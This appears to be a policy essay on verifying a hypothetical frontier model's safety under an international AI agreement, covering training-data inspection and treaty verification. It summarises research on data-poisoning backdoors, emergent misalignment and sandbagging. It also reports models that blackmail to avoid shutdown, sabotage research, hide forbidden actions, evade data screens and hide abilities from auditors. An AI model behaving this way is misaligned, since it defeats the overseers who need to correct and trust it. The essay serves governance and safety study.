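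Filtering is most useful as evidence when a verifier combines it with tests of the finished model. If M scores at chance on a pathogen exam, it may lack the knowledge or be hiding it. A confirmed filter makes concealment less likely, because M had little opportunity to learn the material. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that still fails after many kinds of tampering gives strong evidence that it lacks the ability altogether.

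M's developer could then support a claim with stated limits, such as "M scores at chance on this exam without outside documents, and still scores below an unfiltered model after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on pathogen papers." The comparison requires an unfiltered model of the same size. Training one would double the cost of the project and create the model that the filter was meant to prevent. Developers are more likely to compare smaller models, and the verifier will have to assume that the result holds at M's size.

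## From the training run to dispositions: whether acceptable training shows acceptable behaviour

A filtering record is useful evidence about knowledge because a model has trouble learning facts it never sees. Dispositions are harder to trace to the data, since a model can pick up a bad habit that no training document describes. M's developer might still argue from its training record:

1. Inspectors examined M's training data and found nothing objectionable.
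2. The developer carried out the agreed safety training.
3. Therefore, M behaves acceptably.

Even if a verifier has confirmed both premises with a complete transcript of every stage of training, the conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that data which looks harmless teaches nothing harmful. The second is that safety training also works in situations unlike those used in the training. Experiments since 2025 have found exceptions to both.

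### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favorite animal, although it never saw the instruction.

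An inspector who read every line of this data would see only numbers. However, the effect applies to models that share starting weights. In the earlier example, M started from its own random weights, so the model that wrote a third of M's pre-training text is unlikely to pass on traits this way. The risk is greater in fine-tuning, where a developer may use an earlier version of M to write the examples.

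Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on the size of the adapter they trained and disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, it named wolves in 97.9% of answers with the same prompt, 13% with no system prompt, and under 1% with its usual prompt, which identifies it as Qwen.

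Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is an artifact of training with adapters may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues say that OpenAI doesn't disclose how this service works, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it as updating all the weights. If so, the effect isn't limited to adapters. The effect's sensitivity to the prompt is only partly reassuring, because a tester who used the wrong prompt would have missed the preference for wolves.

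Something similar seems to happen in a company's own training. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied traits that Gemini acquires when it learns from example answers, including confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove these behaviors, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. They don't know which features of the data transmit the behaviors. An inspection should therefore record which model wrote each example as well as what the example contains.

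### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered "emergent misalignment" in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. A comparison model trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way.

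How often this happens depends on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with two random seeds each. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. *Persona-Model Collapse* reports a decline in all four large model families it tested, which fits the pattern that bigger models are more susceptible.

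Three other models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other. One of them was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same size as M. On a ten-point alignment scale, the version trained on insecure code scored 2.06 points below the secure version with one seed and 0.99 points below it with the other. Some of that difference may be measurement noise, but it suggests that two runs with the same data and settings can produce different dispositions. If so, even a perfect description of the recipe would not be enough to establish how M behaves.

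Training settings also affect whether a model becomes misaligned. In the models that did, misalignment appeared late in training, after they had learned 93% of the coding task on average. Stopping earlier avoided the problem, with little loss of coding performance in most cases. An inspector who approved the data without asking how long the developer trained on it would miss this.

A careful inspector would reject a dataset full of insecure code, so these experiments don't directly refute the assumption about harmless-looking data. But they show that a flaw that seems minor, or that inspectors overlook, can have effects far beyond its subject. Other causes are harder to spot. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which individually innocuous biographical facts produced broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent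 Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect after reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards as well as from any text an inspector can read.

Soligo et al. (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They argue that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehavior fits the training data better and is more stable. Their models learned to misbehave narrowly only when the researchers added a term to the training objective. This would explain why ordinary training tends to produce general misbehavior, but an inspector can't use it to identify which datasets will do so.

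### A few hundred documents among billions

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much bad data it takes to plant a backdoor. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

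A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

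If 250 documents were enough for M, an inspector would have almost no chance of finding them by sampling. At 1,000 tokens per document, M's 15 trillion tokens make up 15 billion documents, so a random sample of a million would have less than a 2% chance of including any of the 250. An automated filter could check every document, but it would have to be able to detect the 250, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a million, it would produce 15,000 false alarms.

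M has over five times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments and 58 times as much data, so it is well outside their range. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and a more complicated one might take more examples. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages, but they did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic safety training. Their results show that inspectors can't dismiss a flaw just because it makes up a tiny share of the data, but not that 250 documents would corrupt a finished commercial model.

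Two studies from late 2026 concern the screening of training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues had a Claude model write training data against a screen similar to those Anthropic uses, and it eventually produced data that passed the screen but made a small research model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that, in small models, the same examples can be nearly harmless in one training set but create a backdoor in another. Inspectors who approve each dataset separately may therefore miss the effects of combining them.

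### Safety training that took place

The best evidence on whether safety training carries over to new situations comes from Anthropic. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often models misbehaved in three fictional scenarios. In one of them, the model is about to be shut down and can try to prevent this by blackmailing an engineer. The other two give it opportunities to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Averaged over the three, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it further on different datasets:

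| Further training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data differed most from the tests. In it, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, while in the tests the model itself has to act. The model trained on this data also did best on a separate automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests improved scores on the tests but not on held-out audits. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. But in situations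 far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

This is a serious problem for a verifier who only confirms that the agreed safety training took place. Every example behind the 15% and 3% results showed an AI declining to misbehave, so a rule that required 10,000 such examples would accept either dataset. Even the advice data worked much less well when the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why). Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%. A rule could require the step, but the researchers only learned that it mattered by testing the resulting models.

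Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this targeted harmlessness, so it was an easier test than training for unrelated skills would have been.

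OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results with another model. Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies' results may differ because they used different kinds of later training, but their models and documents also differed.

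Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values, although a certificate for the final stage would have been the same for both.

Safety training can also make a problem harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. It passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompts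 resembled code. The harmless data taught the models to behave well in most contexts but did not remove what they had learned from the code.

Anthropic's experiments with AI agents that design safety training provide more favorable evidence. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and excessive flattery. Their best methods also improved results on a separate behavioral audit and worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But Anthropic cautions that the audit is only a proxy for real-world misbehavior, and that the experiments didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

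Lindsey is more pessimistic in the December 2026 account of the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a broad judgment rather than an experimental result, and it is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some of the many kinds of training they tried carried over much better than others. Most of their experiments used older models, and they don't know how well their methods will work as models become more capable. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A verifier can't assume that M's safety training was one of the kinds that carry over.

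### What the training record still supports

A verified training record can rule out particular causes of bad behavior. If M's developer used no reinforcement learning, M did not learn to cheat from flawed rewards in its own training. If no model related to M wrote any of M's training data, the known form of subliminal learning can't have affected it.

A model can behave badly even if its training contained nothing suspicious. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's blackmail came largely from a gap in its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In unfamiliar situations where it could take actions, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave. Some of that probably came from science fiction, which an inspector would have no reason to reject.

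The record can also raise or lower the probability of bad behavior. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and checked for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested whether a forecaster could predict from the data which failures would become more common. Leading AI models that simply read samples of the data and made a judgment did little better than guessing, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

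Their own system reached 0.80. An AI auditor searches the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. Another step scores how strongly and broadly the data pushes toward misbehavior. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with how common the failure is in general and how often the model already showed it. The researchers fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones and on new datasets.

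About 22% of the test cases showed the failure in question. The system was right about 70% of the time on a balanced set of cases. If it is equally accurate for good and bad outcomes, a reassuring forecast lowers the probability of a failure from 22% to

(0.22 × 0.3) / (0.22 × 0.3 + 0.78 × 0.7) ≈ 11%,

and a worrying forecast raises it to about 40%. This is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but an 11% chance of increased deception is too high for a verifier to skip the tests.

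Process evidence may be most valuable for choosing those tests. Dubiński and colleagues could find the hidden misalignment because they knew that the model had trained on code. A tester without the training record would have had little reason to ask for answers in that format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), suggests a more systematic approach. Its authors measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model tended to behave, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehavior across 12 combinations of models and datasets. M's testers could use the training record with this method to pick prompts close to any questionable data, though this would not reveal problems in data that nobody had questioned.

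### What would justify a stronger conclusion

To infer M's behavior from its training record alone, the verifier would need a tested regularity linking a training recipe to a disposition. For example, studies might show that at least 99% of models of M's kind trained with recipe R report a failed test as passed in fewer than one coding task in 10,000. Confirming that M's developer followed R would then be strong evidence about M. No published study comes close to establishing such a regularity for a leading model.

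The recipe would have to cover everything known to affect the outcome, including the earlier stages of training, the length of each stage and the models that wrote the data. Researchers would then have to repeat the recipe with different random seeds and compare the results with models trained without it. If 30 independent runs all produced well-behaved models, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such runs go wrong. Supporting the 99% figure in the example would take about 300 runs, all with the same result.

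Training M from scratch 30 times would occupy its original cluster for nearly four years, so researchers would have to repeat only the later stages or use smaller models. Results from smaller models can be misleading. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so someone who had tested the insecure-code data only on small models might have declared it safe. Before relying on a regularity for larger models, researchers would need to check that it predicts their behaviour correctly. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested their forecasts on stronger models, but only for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and they measured most outcomes with multiple-choice questions. In a more realistic audit of GPT-4.1, they could not clearly show that removing the examples their system flagged made the model behave better.

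A regularity that holds for honest developers may also fail for dishonest ones. Once a rule specifies which recipes count as safe, a developer can search for data that satisfies the rule but has a different effect, much as the Claude model did with Anthropic's screen. Researchers should have an opposing team try to make the regularity fail. An agreement could also fix the safety data in advance. This would leave developers less room to search, but it would make it harder for them to adopt better methods.

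Finally, the researchers would have to measure the disposition in all these models. They would face the same difficulties as anyone who tests M, including rare failures, hidden triggers and models that recognize tests. They would have some advantages, since they could check their methods on models built with known flaws and examine every checkpoint without exposing a company's secrets. But if their tests failed to detect a kind of deception, the regularity would not account for it, and every developer who followed the recipe could receive the same false assurance.

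## Combining the claims in an international agreement

No training recipe tested so far can guarantee how the resulting model behaves, so an agreement about dangerous models can't rest on process claims alone. States have to decide which claims to check and how to combine them.

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement about preparing for such an agreement, and 1,224 of them soon signed it. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's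 chief executive, and OpenAI's Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) described its wording as careful and slightly vague, and it doesn't specify what anyone would verify.

A company that builds verification hardware suggested some answers. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives three examples of claims that the tools could check:

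- These chips run only inference, not training.
- The model running on these chips, perhaps for a company's own AI research, is one that passed certain tests.
- Training follows agreed code and data.

The inference-only claim is a negative process claim, and the claim about code and data is a positive one. The claim about the tested model combines an artifact claim (which model is running) with a property claim (how it scored). Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most.

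### The four subgoals

A list of claims like Amodo's may have gaps that a cheater could use. Baker and colleagues provide a way to look for them. They started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and divided the verification of large-scale AI work into four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What the verifier checks | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared training, inference and other work took place as declared | Process and artifact |
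| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the required properties | Property for models, process for data and code |
| 2.A | Known data centers did no large undeclared work | Process (negative) |
| 2.B | Nobody has a large hidden stock of chips | None directly, but it limits which process claims can be true |

"Large" here means the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. If all four subgoals hold, nobody can have broken the rules on that scale, because every large use of chips is either declared or undeclared. The subgoals together mean that the declarations are accurate, the declared uses are allowed, and there are no undeclared large uses on known or hidden chips.

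Subgoal 1.A covers false declarations about M's history or its present location. For example, the prover might misstate the training data or name the wrong weights as the ones that answer customers. Subgoal 1.B covers breaches that the prover has declared truthfully, such as serving M without a required approval.

The framework covers only compliance with the rules, and Baker and colleagues leave open whether a given rule addresses the danger it is meant to reduce. Where a rule can't target the danger precisely, they suggest setting a conservative threshold and reassessing regularly. A state that relies on the agreement for its safety therefore needs a fifth premise, that the rule serves its purpose.

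### Which claim should carry the agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses compute limits as a proxy while safety cases are immature. These limits have the practical advantage that inspectors could begin right away by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

The paper's most promising way to classify what chips are doing is to restrict the connections between them. A group of 128 chips might exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside, with enough capacity for text but not for training updates. An answer of 1,000 tokens is a few kilobytes, whereas one full set of gradients for M is 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. The slow link would make it inefficient to combine many groups in one training run, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

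This would be good evidence against a large run but poor evidence for a strict inference-only claim. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s could fine-tune M on 100 million tokens in under 15 minutes without using the outside link.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. This processor would sign a "receipt" for each result, recording what data went into it and how much computation it took. Receipts from many chips could be combined into a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP", with no further details.

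The same hardware could run a secret test on M and release only the score, so the developer would not see the questions and the evaluator would not see the weights. Petrie and colleagues consider such tests more useful than claims about training for assessing a model's capabilities and safety, which are hard to infer from technical facts about a training run. The hardware could also require tests at regular intervals during training and stop the run if the model's score exceeded a limit.

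They concede that it is very difficult to design tests that work on a model trained to underperform. The hardware might be able to show that no such training took place, but doing so without exposing the developer's secrets is also very difficult. Their preferred property claim would therefore need support from a process claim.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, show how much depends on the type of agreement. They make four pessimistic assumptions:

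- Developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms improve rapidly.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover that secret work too.

Even so, they judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared goal. States could also verify agreements to share chips or knowledge about AI risks, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. States cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect that verification of rules about AI-enabled weapons would still be limited by then.

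These differences come largely from the claims each agreement requires. A joint institution can show its members how it uses their money and chips. A regulation requires credible claims about computations inside another state's data centers, which Harack and colleagues identify as the central difficulty. A state that sends chips abroad relies instead on a process claim about what the recipient will do with them.

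Safety engineers have had a similar debate about process and product evidence. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, requires more rigorous development and checking when a failure would be more serious. In *Process and Product Certification Arguments* (2006), Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly objected that following a prescribed process doesn't establish how safe the resulting software is. They wanted certification to rest on evidence about the product, with arguments about the process to show why that evidence is trustworthy.

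Regulators had a good reason to rely on process, though. A catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. M's testers have the same difficulty with rare failures, but they have much less experience of which processes produce safe results.

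For an agreement about risk, Habli and Kelly's approach still seems right. M's test results would be the main evidence. Process and artifact evidence would show that the testers had the right weights, that nobody trained M to underperform, and that the developer was not using an untested variant.

### One clause applied to M

Suppose a treaty contains the clause "No model above risk level X is deployed at scale without approval." The states must first define its terms:

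- **Model** means the weights together with the adapters, system prompt, filters and tools in the declared configuration.
- **Above risk level X** means a score of at least *t* on agreed tests, with an agreed budget for elicitation.
- **Deployed** includes use inside the company. Otherwise, a developer could automate its research with a dangerous model and never need approval.
- **At scale** means on more than 1,000 high-end chips.
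- **Approval** applies to one fingerprint and one configuration, and lapses if either changes.

M's developer claims that M is below level X and therefore needs no approval. For the verifier to accept this, and for the clause to provide the intended protection, five links have to hold:

| Link | Claims | Kind | Bridging assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use is accurate (1.A) | The declared chips run the weights with fingerprint *h* in the declared configuration | Artifact | The requests that the verifier checked are typical of the rest |
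| Declared use is allowed (1.B) | The testers had the same weights and configuration; M scored below *t* | Artifact and property | The elicitation was as good as anything users or attackers will manage; the tests covered the relevant uses; M did not hide its ability |
| No undeclared use of known chips (2.A) | No other model runs on more than 1,000 of them without a declaration | Process and artifact (negative) | The declared jobs are genuine; the unexplained chip-hours are too few for such a deployment |
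| No hidden chips (2.B) | Nobody has an undeclared cluster of more than 1,000 chips | Inventory of equipment | The chip records are complete; inspectors would notice missing or substituted chips |
| The clause serves its purpose | None | None | A score below *t* means acceptable risk; smaller deployments are tolerable; several permitted models are not dangerous in combination |

If M scored above *t*, M's developer would instead have to show that the developer had an approval covering fingerprint *h* and the current configuration. The property claim would still matter, because whoever approved M presumably relied on evidence that its safeguards work.

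The table includes no claim about M's training compute or data. A rule about deployment doesn't strictly require one, but training records would help the verifier judge whether M hid its ability during the tests, and could reveal an undeclared variant that the testers should have examined.

The limit of 1,000 chips still allows about 60 million answers of 1,000 tokens each per day, if the chips are H100s running M at 10% utilization. A criminal group could do serious damage with far fewer chips, and a novice who wants to build a weapon needs only one copy of M. The clause therefore works better against dangers that grow with the number of copies, such as the rapid automation of AI research, than against dangers from a single user.

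A developer could also divide a dangerous system into several models that each score below *t* and pass text to one another. Petrie and colleagues raise this problem for their hardware, which could not easily detect that a permitted model was part of a larger system. They suggest regular reports on what each model is for, and stricter limits to leave a margin for such tricks. For this clause, the states should also test the complete system that users or researchers work with.

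### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the verifier is 95% confident in each of the five links. The probability that at least one of them fails can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities of failure, so the probability that all five hold is at least

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 75%.

With 95% confidence in each of five links, overall confidence would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%, if the links were independent. It could be as high as 95% if the links always failed together. A verifier who doesn't know how the failures are related can count on only 75%, and would need 98% confidence in each link to guarantee 90% overall.

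Most links contain several premises. The link for subgoal 1.B has five: two claims and three assumptions. Guaranteeing 95% confidence in that link would require 99% confidence in each premise. Since auditors in the sandbagging experiment couldn't reliably identify models that were hiding their abilities, nobody could justify 99% confidence that M wasn't hiding its own. For a model like M today, 75% is therefore optimistic.

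Deliberate cheating lowers the chance of detection. Suppose a violation of subgoal 1.A, 1.B or 2.A has a 95% chance of being detected, but a hidden cluster has only a 50% chance. If violations were spread evenly over the four subgoals, the verifier would catch 84% of them. But a cheater who knows these odds will build the hidden cluster and escape detection half the time. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate a regime's strength from its weakest subgoal. This is an approximation, since a hidden cluster might be too expensive, or a cheater might combine small violations of several subgoals.

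If the verifier began with a 20% suspicion that the other state would cheat, a clean inspection should lower it to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

If the verifier used the average detection rate of 84%, it would wrongly calculate 4% instead of 11%. Raising detection from 95% to 99% for the three stronger subgoals would not change the 11%. Raising it from 50% to 80% for hidden clusters would reduce the 11% to about 5%.

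#### Six layers

One way to strengthen a weak subgoal is to check it by several independent methods. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals:

1. Security features built into the AI chips, which record or restrict what the chips do.
2. Network taps, which intercept the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors that measure quantities such as power, combined with re-running samples of the declared work.
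4. Whistleblower programs.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence agencies.

If three layers each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden cluster and failed independently, at least one would find it 87.5% of the time. But layers can share weaknesses. The taps and sensors may both send data to the same trusted cluster for analysis, so a flaw in that cluster could defeat both. A government that staffs a secret project with loyal people weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

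A secret project is also more likely to be reported if more people work on it. If each of 100 people had a 2% chance of reporting it, and they decided independently, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report. With only 10 people, the chance would be 18%. Whistleblowing is therefore more useful against a large training program than against a few engineers who run a stolen copy of M.

Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until these have been researched and tested substantially further. Amodo describes some of this work, including its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing. At Lucid's site, a government-funded team attacks verification systems and publishes the results, including the failures.

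Extra layers of verification can't ensure that complying with the clause achieves its purpose. For example, six independent checks could confirm that M scored below *t* without showing that *t* is a safe threshold.

### Grading confidence

The states also need a common way to express how thorough a check was. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant for audits of companies, but the highest is supposed to provide "treaty-grade" confirmation. For M's clause, the levels would leave different questions open:

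| Level | Duration and access | Main doubt that remains | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; access to the model through an interface, plus some internal information | The auditors take most of the company's statements on trust | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | The company may be hiding other systems or training runs | $1 million or more |
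| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company may have compromised the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Someone may have found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if companies, governments and philanthropists invested heavily and soon.

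A single grade for the whole agreement could mislead. Auditors might confirm with tamper-evident logs that every server runs M, but rely on a three-week test to establish what M can do. The claim about the servers would deserve AAL-4 and the claim about M's abilities AAL-1. It would be better to grade each claim separately and cap the grade of the overall conclusion at the lowest of them.

The levels also measure protection against error and deception by the company more than the quality of the underlying science. Brundage and colleagues note that the best alignment techniques could still have unknown weaknesses even at AAL-3. Even a thorough audit of M's developer might not find chips that its government had hidden at a military base. Subgoal 2.B requires nationwide chip records and inspections.

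The states should decide in advance how to treat a refusal of access. When a company withholds access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Baker and colleagues suggest responses to ambiguous evidence that range from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary shutdowns of data centers and partial penalties.

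### How much verification is enough

Some critics doubt that arms control is a suitable model for AI. NIPP (2026), a US think tank, argues that the American and Chinese governments make a "category error" when they treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It regards AI as a general-purpose technology and says states are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy.

This is a good objection to any treaty that would limit the number of AI systems. It is less persuasive against M's clause, which allows any number of models and restricts only the large-scale use of dangerous ones. The IAEA's nuclear safeguards are a precedent for this approach. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes them from arms-control verification, which checks whether states keep to agreed limits on weapons or tests. Safeguards allow civilian nuclear power and aim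 to detect in time if a state diverts a significant quantity of material that it could use in weapons.

Like nuclear safeguards, M's clause leaves most uses alone and is meant to detect diversion. The comparison has limits, because a bomb will always need a certain amount of nuclear material, while the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The states would have to review both the risk tests and the 1,000-chip limit regularly.

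Panda warns against planning around worst cases, though the stakes make them hard to ignore. A government that assumes its rival will succeed at every conceivable evasion can't accept any evidence of compliance. Panda says the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, although the available technology also set limits.

In the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, for example, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the number of inspections to require was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides did not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

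Demands for more certainty about compliance can also increase doubt. Inspectors who study how a state's data center uses its chips may learn how fast the state can expand its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. To protect these secrets, the state restricts the inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then cite this doubt to demand more access. Daley argues that better analysis can intensify this cycle, because the methods that detect violations also extract more secrets from the same data.

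He proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from everything else they could reveal, and that the inspected state be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. He considers it still conjecture whether this can work against a determined government. A device that reports only whether M scored below *t* would be one attempt at this separation, but repeated reports might still reveal how quickly the developer's models were improving.

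Weak verification also carries risks, because inspectors may discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. They would then have "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. M's weights fit on a portable drive, so closing the data center a month later would not recover the copies. An agreement therefore needs to set both a minimum probability of detection and a time limit. For M's clause, the states might require a 90% chance of finding an unapproved deployment on 5,000 chips within 30 days. They could then test whether their equipment meets that standard, and neither side could easily raise the standard whenever agreement came close.

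How demanding the standard should be depends on what a state could gain by cheating. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement is stable if detection is fast enough that a cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncoordinated race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and states value victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

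A rough calculation shows how these numbers fit together. Let the existing balance be worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. Cheating is then worth about

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

almost the same as complying. Under these assumptions, verification doesn't have to make cheating impossible. It has to catch cheating early enough to keep the advantage small. But if a state valued victory at three times the existing balance, detection would have to cut its chance of winning to about 37%. A state that expects a short lead to become permanent may value victory even more highly than that, and Daley cautions that verification can't create an interest in restraint where none exists.
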